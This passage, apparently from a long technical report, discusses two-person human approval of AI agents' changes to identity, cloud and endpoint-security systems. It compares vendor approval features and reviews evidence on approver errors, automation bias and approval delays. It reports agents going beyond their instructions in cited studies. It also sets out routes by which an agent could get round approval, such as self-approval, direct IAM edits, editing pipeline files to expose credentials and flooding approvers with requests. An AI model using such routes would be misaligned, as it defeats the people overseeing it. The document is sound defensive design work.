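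Step four needs testing because Microsoft tells programs to resend the original request but does not explain what happens if the second version differs. An administrator can get approval for a harmless script, change one line and resend it with the same approval code. The administrator can also try using a code twice. If Intune accepts the changed script or the reused code, the executor has to keep the approved copy and enforce single use itself.

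A company can also exclude a program from approval if nobody can update its code yet. A second administrator must approve the exclusion, which applies only when the program uses its own credential. Reinhard considers exclusions the more realistic option for fully unattended automation, but he calls each one a bypass and advises keeping the list small. An agent should never be on that list, though people will be tempted to exclude one that keeps stopping at error 403.

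Two people can approve an agent's change in two ways. In the simpler one, the agent drafts the change, a person reads it and submits it under her own login, and a colleague approves it. This works only if the agent can't use her session. For frequent requests, one person can approve the change in the company's own policy gate, the executor then submits it to Intune, and another person approves it there. Nobody can give both approvals if the two groups of approvers share no members. The Intune approver should read the script or device list itself, since the agent may have written the justification.

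### Google Workspace settings

Google Workspace, an email and office service, has a similar feature for changes in its administration console. Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions* lists two-step verification, account recovery and sign-in through an outside provider such as Okta among the settings covered. It also lists domain-wide delegation, which lets a program act on behalf of the organisation's users. The feature comes only with certain Enterprise and Education editions.

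Google requires only one approver, who must also have the right to make the change. The approver sees the current and proposed settings, which is better than seeing only a justification. Once the change is approved, Google applies it without further action from the requester. If nobody answers within three days, the request expires.

Google has separate approval switches for changes made through its public APIs, but its instructions describe them only for third-party sign-in providers and domain management. Until a test shows otherwise, a company should assume that an agent with a credential for other settings can change them without approval. It is safer to let the agent draft changes, then have one person request them in the console and another approve them.

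The process for turning off two-person approval also needs testing. Google's instructions for turning the feature off require a super administrator's login and mention no second approval. If one super administrator can turn it off alone, someone who stole that account could do so and then make any change without a second person's approval.

### AWS Multi-party approval

AWS's Multi-party approval is stricter but covers much less. According to *Create an approval team*, a team must have at least three approvers, and each request needs at least two approvals. AWS recommends requiring fewer approvals than the team has members, so that one absence doesn't block requests. According to *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, the requester may be a person or another entity, so a program's request can go through the same process. AWS runs an approved operation automatically with the requester's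 permissions. If the team doesn't approve a request within 24 hours, AWS treats it as rejected.

Changes to a team also need the team's approval, which stops one administrator from adding two friendly approvers. Previously, though, an administrator of IAM Identity Center, the AWS service approvers use to sign in, could get around this by resetting the approvers' credentials and signing in as them. AWS added a one-time code in February 2026 to prevent this (AWS, 2026). Approvers can still read a request without the code, but to vote they must enter the six digits sent to their email. They have ten minutes and at most three attempts. In May, AWS announced the same check for its protected backup vaults (AWS, 2026).

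Approvers receive their codes by email, so the security of their email accounts is part of the control. At the invented company, staff sign in to email through Okta, so someone who controlled Okta could open two approvers' mailboxes and read both codes. A help desk agent with access to those mailboxes could also read them. The company should keep agents out of approvers' mailboxes and require two approvals before anyone resets an approver's login. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) describes test requests that show whether approvers still respond.

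However, the feature does not cover ordinary changes to cloud permissions. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists protected operations in only two services. The AWS Backup operations mainly control who can restore data from an isolated backup vault, and the AWS Payment Cryptography operations control which certificates the service trusts when it imports and exports keys. Ordinary IAM changes are not on the list, so an agent with the necessary permission can attach AdministratorAccess to a role without triggering an approval, even if the company has created approval teams.

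In December 2026 AWS previewed Greenlight, a service that relies on rules where other companies use human reviewers. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that customers set limits for their agents and the service uses mathematical logic to prove that the agents stay within them. Part of its appeal is that agents no longer have to wait for people. *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (KBY Technologies, 2026) points out that a reliably enforced rule can still be wrong.

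Greenlight could be useful as the part of a policy gate that blocks forbidden actions. For example, a rule that no agent may grant itself administrator rights is clear enough for software to enforce. But Greenlight can't verify whether a contractor's manager really asked for access.

AWS also previewed a separate identity for each agent. This would help a gate distinguish an agent's requests from its sponsor's, but KBY Technologies found no explanation of how the new identities will work with existing IAM roles.

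### Role activation and protected actions in Entra ID

Entra ID's approval feature is part of Privileged Identity Management, which lets an administrator activate a role for a limited time when she needs it. A company can require approval before activation and name several approvers. Microsoft states that the first approver to answer decides the request and that multi-step approval is not supported, so a company can't require two approvers to agree. Programs can't approve requests, and unanswered requests lapse after 24 hours.

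In November 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced a preview that extends this temporary access to AI agents, but did not specify how many people must approve a request. A company trying the preview should assume that one person can approve access, and that the approval will cover a role rather than a particular change.

In December Microsoft (2026) made custom extensions for role activation generally available, which let customers run their own checks during activation. In principle, a check could refuse the role unless another person's approval had already been recorded in the company's gate. That would give two human approvals, but they would still cover only access.

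Protected actions recheck an administrator's identity before a sensitive change. They don't require a second person's approval, though they are sometimes mistaken for a feature that does. According to Microsoft, the administrator may have to use a stronger login, such as a hardware key instead of a phone prompt, or a specially secured workstation, even if she signed in normally an hour earlier. Requiring the key can stop an attacker who has taken over her session but doesn't have it.

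The identity prompt doesn't involve a second person. If an agent is working through a user's session, the prompt may alert her that something sensitive is about to happen, but it checks her identity without checking whether the change is right. Some programs can't handle the prompt, and Microsoft lists Azure PowerShell, a command-line tool for administrators, among them.

In the December update, Microsoft also previewed a setting that blocks the permanent deletion of critical objects for seven days after someone first deletes them. The setting needs no approver and gives staff time to restore an account that an agent deleted by mistake, but it doesn't help with accounts that an agent wrongly created.

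For occasional changes in Entra ID, the agent can draft the change, one person can request the role, and a colleague can approve it after reading the draft. The first person then makes the change by hand. If requests come every day, it is more practical to give an executor a narrow credential and have the gate collect both approvals.

### Temporary roles in Google Cloud

Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager comes closest to two-person approval for cloud permissions. It uses "entitlements", which set out who may request certain roles, for how long and with whose approval, according to the *Privileged Access Manager overview*. Administrators can require up to five approvals at each of two levels. The second level is in preview and needs the Premium or Enterprise tier of Security Command Center, Google's cloud security product, according to *Approve or deny grants with Privileged Access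 Manager*. An approver may belong to both levels but can approve only once, and a single refusal ends the request.

An agent can request a role in this system and, if an administrator has allowed it, approve one. Google promotes this as a replacement for slow manual checks, with an agent or another program comparing each request with its ticket. That may be fine for routine access, but it defeats the purpose of two-person approval, because agents could give both of the approvals that an entitlement requires.

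In Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager, the setting "Enable Agent Identity and Service Account as Approvers" should be off. Google Cloud's *Configure Privileged Access Manager settings* shows that a project normally inherits this setting from its parent folder or organisation, but an administrator can override it. Turning it off for the whole organisation is therefore not enough without also checking for overrides.

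Even with two human approvers, the agent gets a role and can use it for anything the role allows until the grant expires. Administrators can limit this by attaching conditions to the entitlement so that the role works only on certain resources. Approving a role that can change only one storage bucket for 15 minutes is close to approving the change itself, unlike approving a broad administrator role.

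Privileged Access Manager adds temporary entries to the ordinary IAM policy and later removes them, so anyone who can edit that policy directly doesn't need an entitlement. An agent with that permission could grant itself a permanent role, and the approvers would receive no request.

### Okta, Active Directory and EDR

For Okta, Active Directory and EDR products, it is safest to start by assuming that anyone with a suitable administrator credential can make a change alone. When an account tries to add a member to an Active Directory group, the domain controller checks that the account has permission and then makes the change. Okta's protected actions, like Microsoft's, recheck the same administrator rather than requiring a second person's approval.

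EDR products such as CrowdStrike Falcon, SentinelOne and Microsoft Defender differ in their features and licences, and a product that requires approval for one action may not require it for another. For example, it might require approval for a remote command session but not for excluding a folder from scanning. A company can check this in a few minutes by excluding an empty folder on a test machine, once in the console and once through the API. If either exclusion takes effect before someone else approves it, the company needs to add its own approval control.

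Companies can set Microsoft Defender's antivirus exclusions in Intune configuration policies, and Intune's Multi Admin Approval can hold changes to those policies until a second person approves them. This doesn't cover exclusions that an administrator adds directly on a server. Microsoft has also put Defender's security tasks in the same queue as Intune's approval requests, but that doesn't mean the tasks need a second person's approval.

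If a product can't hold a change for two-person approval, a system in front of it has to. There are two common ways to set this up, and most companies will need both.

#### A tool that holds the credential

Privileged-access tools store administrator passwords and keys and control who can use them. In September 2026, Okta (2026) announced additions to its tool, Okta Privileged Access, including central rules for servers, online applications and Active Directory. Okta plans to release them by the first quarter of 2027 but warns that they may be delayed or never released, and that customers should not base purchases on them.

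One planned feature lets agents retrieve stored credentials "at machine speed" and traces each action to an accountable human. This is better than keeping a password in a script, but for two-person approval, the tool should give powerful credentials only to the executor.

For Active Directory, the administrator might create an account for the executor that can edit only a short list of groups. The privileged-access tool holds that account's password. The administrator then removes the right to edit those groups from everyday accounts, including any that the agent uses. People are most likely to skip this step, because it will inconvenience colleagues who have made such changes by hand for years. But if those colleagues keep the right, an attacker who compromises one of their accounts can make the change without approval.

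A workflow tool such as ServiceNow can collect the two approvals. It should accept only typed requests and pass the approved values to the executor unchanged. Administrators often let any one member of a group release an approval step, so they should check that the workflow waits for two different people. They should also edit a ticket after the first approval and confirm that the edit cancels that approval.

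Active Directory can enforce the end date. Windows Server has supported temporary group membership since 2016, but an administrator must first enable it for the whole directory. The executor can then add m.okafor with a time limit, and the directory will remove the account from the group when the limit expires, even if the executor has stopped working.

#### Configuration as code with two reviews

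Many security settings can also be stored as text files in a code repository. A tool such as Terraform compares the files with the live system and changes the system to match. The agent proposes an edit to a file, two people review it, and an automated pipeline applies it with a credential that the agent can't read. The repository performs many of the gate's functions, and the pipeline is the executor.

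GitHub, the most widely used repository host, can require two approving reviews before an edit takes effect. Administrators should also make GitHub discard existing approvals when the proposed edit changes, and stop administrators from bypassing the rule. Reviews by agents and other programs must not count. GitHub stops people from approving their own proposals, but a sponsor can still approve an edit that their agent proposed from the agent's own account, so at least one review must come from someone other than the sponsor. The files that define the pipeline need the same protection, because an agent that can edit them can make the pipeline reveal or misuse its credential.

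Reviewers also need to see the Terraform plan as well as the edited lines. Terraform works out the plan by comparing the files with its record of the system and with the system itself, so the same edit can have different effects at different times. The pipeline should save the plan, show it to reviewers and apply that saved copy. Terraform won't apply a saved plan if its record has changed since then, though it may not detect a change that someone made by hand in a console.

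This method suits long-lived settings such as AWS permissions, Okta sign-in rules and EDR exclusions. In AWS, a company can use an organisation-wide policy to deny IAM changes to every role except the pipeline's. Such policies don't restrict the organisation's management account, so no agent should have access to it.

Configuration as code can also interfere with temporary access. Google Cloud warns that if Terraform manages an entire IAM policy, it may overwrite the entries that Privileged Access Manager adds. An approved engineer could then lose her access halfway through a repair. Google advises using Terraform resources that manage only their own entries.

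One-time actions, such as password resets, device wipes and commands on a domain controller, can't be written as settings in a file. They need the executor and a tool that holds its credential.

### Comparison of the options

The approval numbers in the table leave out the requester.

| Product or system | What waits for approval | Human approvals required | Requests from software | How to reach two human approvers |
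|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intune Multi Admin Approval | Individual changes, such as wipes, scripts and Intune roles | One | Covered since June 2026, unless excluded | Have a person review and file the agent's draft, or collect one approval in a gate first |
| Entra ID role activation | Temporary use of a role | One, if the company requires approval | Agents in preview; programs can't approve | Use a gate and an executor; a custom check may add a second approval for access |
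| Entra ID protected actions | Nothing; the administrator must pass a stronger login | None | Some programs fail at the login prompt | Use a gate and an executor |
| AWS Multi-party approval | Certain operations in AWS Backup and Payment Cryptography | At least two, from a team of three or more | Covered | Already required; protect the approvers' email |
| Ordinary AWS IAM changes | Nothing under Multi-party approval | None | Not covered | Use configuration as code with two reviews |
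| Google Workspace | Individual changes to listed settings | One | Limited coverage | Have a person review and file the agent's draft; give the agent no administrator credential |
| Google Cloud Privileged Access Manager | Temporary use of a role | Set by the customer, up to five at each of two levels | Covered; agents can also approve if allowed | Require two approvals, bar agents from approving and keep the role narrow |
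| Okta | Test each action; protected actions only recheck the login | Test | Test the programming interface separately | Use configuration as code for sign-in rules, and an executor for resets |
| Active Directory | Assume nothing; the directory applies permitted changes | Assume none | Same permission check as for people | Let only the executor edit powerful groups, after two approvals |
| EDR products | Varies by product and action | Test | Test the programming interface separately | Use configuration as code for exclusions, and an executor for commands |

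## Choosing approvers and keeping their judgements independent

Software can block a change until two people approve it, but it can't make them read the request or judge it independently. Whether they do depends on who they are and what they see before they decide.

### Who may approve

One approver should know the system that the change affects, and the other should be accountable for the damage to the business if the change goes wrong. When the agent asks to add m.okafor to "cloud-admins", the approvers could be an engineer who looks after the AWS accounts and the manager responsible for the customer database. The engineer can see that the group gives its members an administrator role, and the manager knows whether anyone really hired a contractor to move the database this week.

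The person accountable for the consequences of a change is often not the person who wants it. If the database team asks for an EDR exclusion, its manager gets a faster database, but whoever is responsible for the data on that server bears the risk of undetected malware, so that person is the better approver. Some products restrict who can approve. Google Workspace accepts only approvers who could make the change themselves, and few business managers should have that right, so the company would have to collect their approval in its own gate.

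The agent's sponsor should not approve its requests. She wants the task finished and has usually been following it through the agent's own account. Excluding her also means that an attacker who controls both her account and her agent still needs two approvers. As a fallback, very small companies can count the sponsor as an approver if she has read the exact change.

Nobody should approve alongside a colleague whose login they can reset. An Okta administrator could reset the colleague's second factor, enrol his own phone and give both approvals. In a small IT team, everyone can usually reset everyone else's login. One solution is to register the approvers' passkeys directly with the executor and have two other people consent before it accepts a new key. An impostor with a reset Okta login could then open the approval page but couldn't sign an approval.

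Other agents can't count as approvers either, though it makes sense to let them refuse requests. Not all the evidence supports excluding them as approvers, since automated reviewers did better than people in at least one large test.

NIST suggests rotating approvers. Drawing them at random for each request works better than a weekly rota because nobody knows in advance who will review it. If five engineers and five managers can approve requests, and the gate picks one from each group, an attacker who controls one account in each group has a 1 in 25 chance that a request goes to both. The attacker can resubmit the request for another draw, so the gate should send repeated requests to the same pair.

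Approvers should log in with a phishing-resistant method such as a passkey, which works only at the web address it was created for. An attacker can steal and use a one-time code, like the one AWS emails to its approvers, by tricking the approver into typing it on a fake page.

An agent that controls an approver's browser could click "approve" itself, which is another reason for the phone approvals that South recommends. The two approvers also need separate devices. Ideally, at least one of these devices doesn't accept commands from the company's EDR console, because an intruder with access to the console could otherwise change what both approvers see.

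### How often both approvers miss a bad request

Let m be the share of bad requests that each approver wrongly accepts, and let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between their misses. If ρ is 0, one approver's miss says nothing about the other's. If it is 1, they always miss the same requests. The chance that both miss a bad request is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

If each approver is scored 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the product of the two scores is 1 only when both miss, so the average product is the joint miss rate. An average product equals the product of the averages, here m², plus the covariance. For two such scores with the same average m and correlation ρ, the covariance is ρm(1 − m), so the joint miss rate is m² + ρm(1 − m).

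| Each approver misses | Both miss, ρ = 0 | Both miss, ρ = 0.5 | Both miss, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 2.6% | 5% |
| 20% | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| 40% | 16% | 28% | 40% |
| 86% | 75% | 81% | 86% |

If each approver misses 20 percent of bad requests and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, two approvers still let through three fifths as many bad requests as one would. The miss rates in the bottom two rows are close to those from experiments with people supervising agents. In the last row, two independent approvers who each miss 86 percent of bad requests still let through about three quarters of them together.

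Two approvers' misses can be correlated even when they decide separately, because some bad requests are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of the bad requests are easy and half are hard, and each approver misses 5 percent of the easy ones and 35 percent of the hard ones, or 20 percent overall. Both approvers will then miss 0.25 percent of the easy requests and 12.25 percent of the hard ones, which averages 6.25 percent. If their misses were uncorrelated, both would miss only 4 percent.

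Pairing an engineer with a manager can make it less likely that both miss the same bad request, because they find different requests hard. In an invented example, the engineer misses 5 percent of requests containing a technical trick and 35 percent of those with a false business story, and the manager does the reverse. If the two kinds are equally common, each approver misses 20 percent overall, but both miss only 0.05 × 0.35, or 1.75 percent. If the engineer is poor at spotting technical tricks, however, the manager is a weak backup.

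A second approver also refuses some good requests. If each approver wrongly refuses 5 percent and they err independently, at least one of them refuses 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent. Of 20 good requests a week, that is about two refusals instead of one. If their errors are correlated at ρ = 0.5, the figure drops to 7.4 percent. Companies could reduce these wrong refusals by letting the requester try another approver, but a bad request would then have more chances to reach someone who misses the problem.

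### Automation bias with a second person present

Automation bias is the habit of relying on an automated aid instead of looking at other available information. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely to show this bias as people working alone.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail. She and her colleagues had 144 students fly a simulated aircraft, 48 of them alone and the rest in 48 pairs. A monitoring aid told them when to respond to gauges and map positions. Six times it failed to announce an event, and six times it gave a wrong instruction. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. On average they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second crew member made no significant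 difference to either number.

Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not help, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" next to each one. Students who were taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training), but the teaching had no effect on missed events.

The result applies only partly to two-person approval. The students had seconds to react, while approvers have minutes or hours. More importantly, a second approver can stop a change alone, whereas the co-pilot in the study was a distracted helper who couldn't press the buttons and had multiplication problems to work through as well as a screen to help watch. Warnings would probably achieve little with approvers too. People who knew that the aid was fallible, and had reliable gauges in front of them, still followed it more than half the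 time when it was wrong. Approvers face a similar temptation to follow an agent's confident summary.

### What nurses' double checks show

Hospitals offer a closer comparison, because two nurses often have to check a medicine before a patient gets it, either nurse can object, and mistakes can be fatal. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that two checkers do better than one. Only three of the studies were of good quality. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the rule. In the studies that reported compliance, nurses carried out between 52 and 97 percent of the required double checks.

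The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, replied to the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*. It agreed that good studies were scarce but defended the judicious use of independent double checks. This is compatible with the review, because a lack of good evidence that a practice works is not evidence that it fails.

Later work suggests why the results are so mixed. Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses, and the nurses did one for more than 90 percent of them. But only 36 of the checks, or 1 percent, were independent. Almost all the others were "primed" checks, in which one nurse gave the other information that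 could sway her, such as the dose the first nurse had worked out. The mandatory checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors, and each took 6.4 minutes on average.

When nurses double-checked a dose that didn't require it, the odds of an error were 29 percent lower. They may have paid more attention when they had a reason to check, but nurses who volunteer for extra checks may also be more careful in other ways.

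*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in 2026, tested independent checks directly by having 82 nurses give simulated medicines with planted errors. A nurse checking alone caught 66.3 percent of the errors, and two nurses checking separately caught 77.7 percent. By the formula, the pair would have caught about 89 percent if their misses had been unrelated. The result corresponds to a ρ of about 0.5, assuming that each nurse worked as well in a pair as alone.

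That assumption is doubtful. The trial found signs of social loafing, where people try less hard when they share a task. Nurses with under five years' experience caught 26 percent more errors when checking alone than as the first checker of a pair, and they gained nothing overall from double-checking. Experienced nurses caught 63.2 percent of errors with single-checking and 82.5 percent with double-checking. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), an earlier simulation trial, also found that pairs caught more errors than single nurses but still missed many.

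Nurses skip double-checks or do them less thoroughly because of interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a free colleague or a feeling that the check is unnecessary, according to *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies. The review also cites earlier findings that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior's work and that each checker may leave the responsibility to the other.

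Nurses compare a label with a prescription, so they know what a correct answer looks like. Approvers often have the harder task of working out what access a group membership leads to, and unlike nurses, they may face an attacker who is trying to fool them. The exact percentages therefore mean little for administrators. The difference between primed and independent checks seems much more likely to carry over, because it comes from how two people share a judgement. An administrator who messages a colleague "I've been through this one, can you approve it?" is asking for a primed check, even though the log would still show two names.

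### How people respond to agents' requests

Most of the evidence on how people approve agents' actions comes from programmers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent by August 2026. Most of the prompts were probably harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39 percent of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that people engage more with a whole plan than with a single command, although some of those rejections will have been about taste rather than danger.

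Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6 percent said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain privileges, the kinds that need two approvers. People tend to overstate how careful they are in surveys, so the careful groups are probably smaller than reported.

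Anthropic also ran a controlled test of how well people spot a dangerous request. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a practice environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

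Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated reviewer, so it had a reason to want people to do badly. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, and they saw one bad command among many harmless ones. An approver who reads four serious requests a week, about systems she is responsible for, should do far better than 13.6 percent. But the commands in the test were clearly dangerous, and attackers would try to disguise theirs.

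In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3 percent of these unrequested actions, ranging from 20.6 percent for a public post about the user's travels to 88.2 percent for a phone call to the airport. The same participants blocked about 6 percent of the actions the task needed, close to the 5 percent in the calculation above. Many of the unrequested actions were mild or useful, so participants approved some of them deliberately rather than by oversight, and 40 percent is too high an estimate of the error rate for administrators guarding a login system.

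Effort and confidence are poor guides to whether an approver has really checked a change. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, even though their success at finding defects varied widely.

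#### Why an automated reviewer should only refuse

In the same test with paid testers, Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that it had let through. These results might lead a company to question whether it needs human approvers.

Anthropic reports that an earlier version of the reviewer missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. The owner of the business consequence can find out whether someone with authority really wants the change. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

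An automated reviewer is therefore worth having in front of the two approvers, able to refuse requests but not approve them. It then can't let through anything the two people would have stopped, unless they check less carefully because they know it is there. The flight experiments suggest they might. In another of Skitka's studies, students with a monitoring aid missed an average of 2.44 of six events that it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without one, although the aid improved their performance overall.

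### Five working rules

These studies suggest five rules for how approvers should work. None tested a rule on pairs of administrators approving identity changes, so "tested" in the table means tested in a comparable task.

| Rule | Standing | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each approver votes before seeing the other's vote | Partly tested | Independent checks beat single checks in a trial with nurses, while primed checks showed no benefit on the wards |
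| Evidence comes from the source system, not the agent's summary | Tested on AI reviewers only | AI reviewers caught more when they did not read the agent's own text |
| The screen states plainly what will change | Partly tested on people | Volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests with a fuller screen |
| Each approver writes a reason | Only plausible | Making pilots accountable had no significant effect |
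| Each approver has a maximum number of requests per shift | Only plausible | Testers caught less as prompts piled up, but the studies did not test a limit |

**Blind first votes.** The gate should send both approvers the same neutral notice and hide whether the other has voted until both have. This helps a junior engineer who would hesitate to contradict a senior one. Afterwards the approvers can discuss the request, but a refusal should stand. If new facts come up, the agent can file a new request, and both people vote again. Intune and GitHub make blind voting harder. In Intune, the requester has to contact the approver personally and could influence their vote, and GitHub displays each review as soon as the reviewer submits it. A company using such products can collect the first votes in its own gate.

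**Evidence from the source.** In the sample request for m.okafor, the gate already fetches the evidence itself, an approach that Anthropic's tests of its automated reviewer indirectly support. The reviewer did worse when it could read the agent's messages and the results of the agent's tools. It missed the least when it saw only the agent's actions, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for, so Anthropic chose to show it the actions and the user's own messages. A similar screen would suit human approvers. It would show the exact change and the sponsor's original instruction in her own words, with no explanation by the agent. It is not known whether people would benefit as much as the software did. They may be harder to persuade than a language model, but they are also more likely to stop reading a long screen and look for a summary.

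Approvers need a plain statement of what a change will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents handling users' files. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information. The prompts showed commands rather than their effects, so a user who approved running a setup script also approved whatever it contained. The gate's top line for m.okafor could read: "m.okafor will be able to act as an administrator in one AWS account until 18:00 on 11 December. An administrator there can read the key to the EDR console."

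In Hossain and colleagues' experiment with approval screens, the details and history helped more than the plain sentence. The screen should therefore show the sentence above the details, not in place of them.

Each approver should give a written reason that names something they checked, such as "Phoned R. Lind, who confirmed the contract." This gives them a small incentive to check something and gives an investigator something to follow up, but it may do no more than that. In a flight simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, making airline pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change how they did. Pilots who felt accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but requiring a written reason can't make an approver feel accountable.

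The same pilots tended to remember signals that had never appeared, so the gate should also record which evidence each approver opened. Refusing must not take more typing than approving, or tired people will approve to save effort.

The question above the text box probably matters more than the box. The word "Verify" had no effect in the flight simulator, but nurses caught far more identity errors when specifically instructed to check a patient's identity. The engineer might therefore have to answer "What can this account reach after the change?" and the manager "Who told you that this person needs the access?"

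A cap on requests per shift could help protect a reviewer's attention, which *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats as a limited resource. As an illustration, the paper compares a guard that sends a person five requests a day with one that sends 500. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the person is clicking by habit and may approve a malicious one. The fall from 17 to 5 percent among Anthropic's testers is consistent with this.

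Capping the number of prompts can keep a good reviewer from tiring, but it can't make up for a bad approval screen. In Yan's experiment, participants who had set rules in advance saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 66.8 percent of the excessive actions that reached them. Their own rules determined which prompts they saw, so the comparison isn't clean, but fewer prompts clearly didn't make them strict. Anthropic's testers did badly even at the start of a session.

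A limit of five requests per shift seems reasonable for changes that need two approvers. At 15 minutes each, that is an hour and a quarter of careful reading. In the earlier example, ten approvers with four requests a week each would almost never reach the limit, so reaching it would suggest that something unusual was happening. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* relays a warning from Google DeepMind about attacks meant to wear reviewers down. Once an approver reaches the limit, further requests should go to someone else or wait, but never run automatically. The gate also needs to limit how many requests one agent can have pending. Otherwise, a compromised agent could use up every approver's allowance early in the shift and leave nobody free to approve a genuine change.

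## Waiting time, emergencies and lockouts

Careful approval takes time, and during an attack the intruder can use that time to go further into the company's systems. Some of the response therefore has to start before anyone approves it. The approval system also needs a way to keep working when the systems around it fail.

### How fast intruders move

Security companies often measure an intruder's speed by breakout time, the period between getting into one machine and moving to another. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, 65 percent faster than the year before. The fastest took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the attackers began copying data within four minutes of getting in. These figures are based on intrusions CrowdStrike's own staff saw, and the company sells software that promises a fast response.

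Attackers who use AI agents can work at a pace no human could sustain. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) relays CrowdStrike's account of an agent inside an Argentine healthcare organisation's network. After security controls blocked its first attempt, the agent took 29 seconds to try another route to the domain controller. Seventeen minutes later it had taken five password hashes (scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to crack). *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) describes another intrusion, in which an agent ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes. CrowdStrike's executives now consider breakout time obsolete, although they haven't agreed on a replacement.

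*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident response business Mandiant, reports that the median time between a break-in and the hand-off to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This is partly because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The figure is easy to misread, because such hand-offs appeared in only 9 percent of the year's investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Across all investigations, the median intruder had been inside for 14 days before anyone noticed, and half an hour's wait for approval hardly matters in a case like that.

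Approval delay matters greatly in the fastest attacks. Palo Alto Networks' *IdentitySecOps* (2026) reports that the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft within 72 minutes, and that the company's simulated attack, which used AI at every stage, took 25 minutes. The paper attributes slow responses partly to tickets that pass between security and identity teams, and it counts approval requests as the same kind of delay. That criticism is fair, although the company sells a product to remove the delay.

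The wait for approval also starts only after someone has detected the attack. In September 2026, AI agents carried out most of an attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run non-profit. Columbus reports that the institute detected the attack in 19 minutes but took 19 hours to first respond and another nine hours to contain it. A company with paid night staff should contain an attack in far less than 28 hours. But if it also takes 19 minutes to detect an intruder and the approver takes another ten, the average breakout time has already passed.

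### How long two approvals take

Suppose that each approver takes T = 20 minutes on average to respond, meaning to open the request after the policy gate sends a notice. Suppose also that the response times are independent and exponentially distributed. In an exponential distribution, a person who has been silent for half an hour is no more or less likely to respond in the next minute than someone who has just received the notice. If the gate notifies n people, the first responds after T/n on average and the second after a further T/(n − 1), so the average wait for two is

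T/n + T/(n − 1)

The average wait is 30 minutes (20/2 + 20/1) if two named approvers must both respond, and 9 minutes (20/5 + 20/4) if any two of five can approve.

The calculation so far assumes that everyone is reachable. If each person is reachable 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, two named approvers are both reachable 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). With three people in the pool, all three are reachable 72.9 percent of the time and exactly two are reachable 24.3 percent of the time, so at least two are reachable 97.2 percent of the time.

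| Who can approve | Average wait | Enough people reachable, at 90% each | Enough people reachable, at 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named person | 20 minutes | 90% | 50% |
| Two named people | 30 minutes | 81% | 25% |
| Any two of three | 17 minutes | 97.2% | 50% |
| Any two of five | 9 minutes | 99.95% | 81% |
| One of five engineers and one of five managers | 6 minutes | Over 99.9% | 94% |

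Getting approval from any two people in a large enough pool is faster than waiting for one named approver, so requiring a second approval need not slow changes down. The size of the pool affects waiting time more than the number of approvals does.

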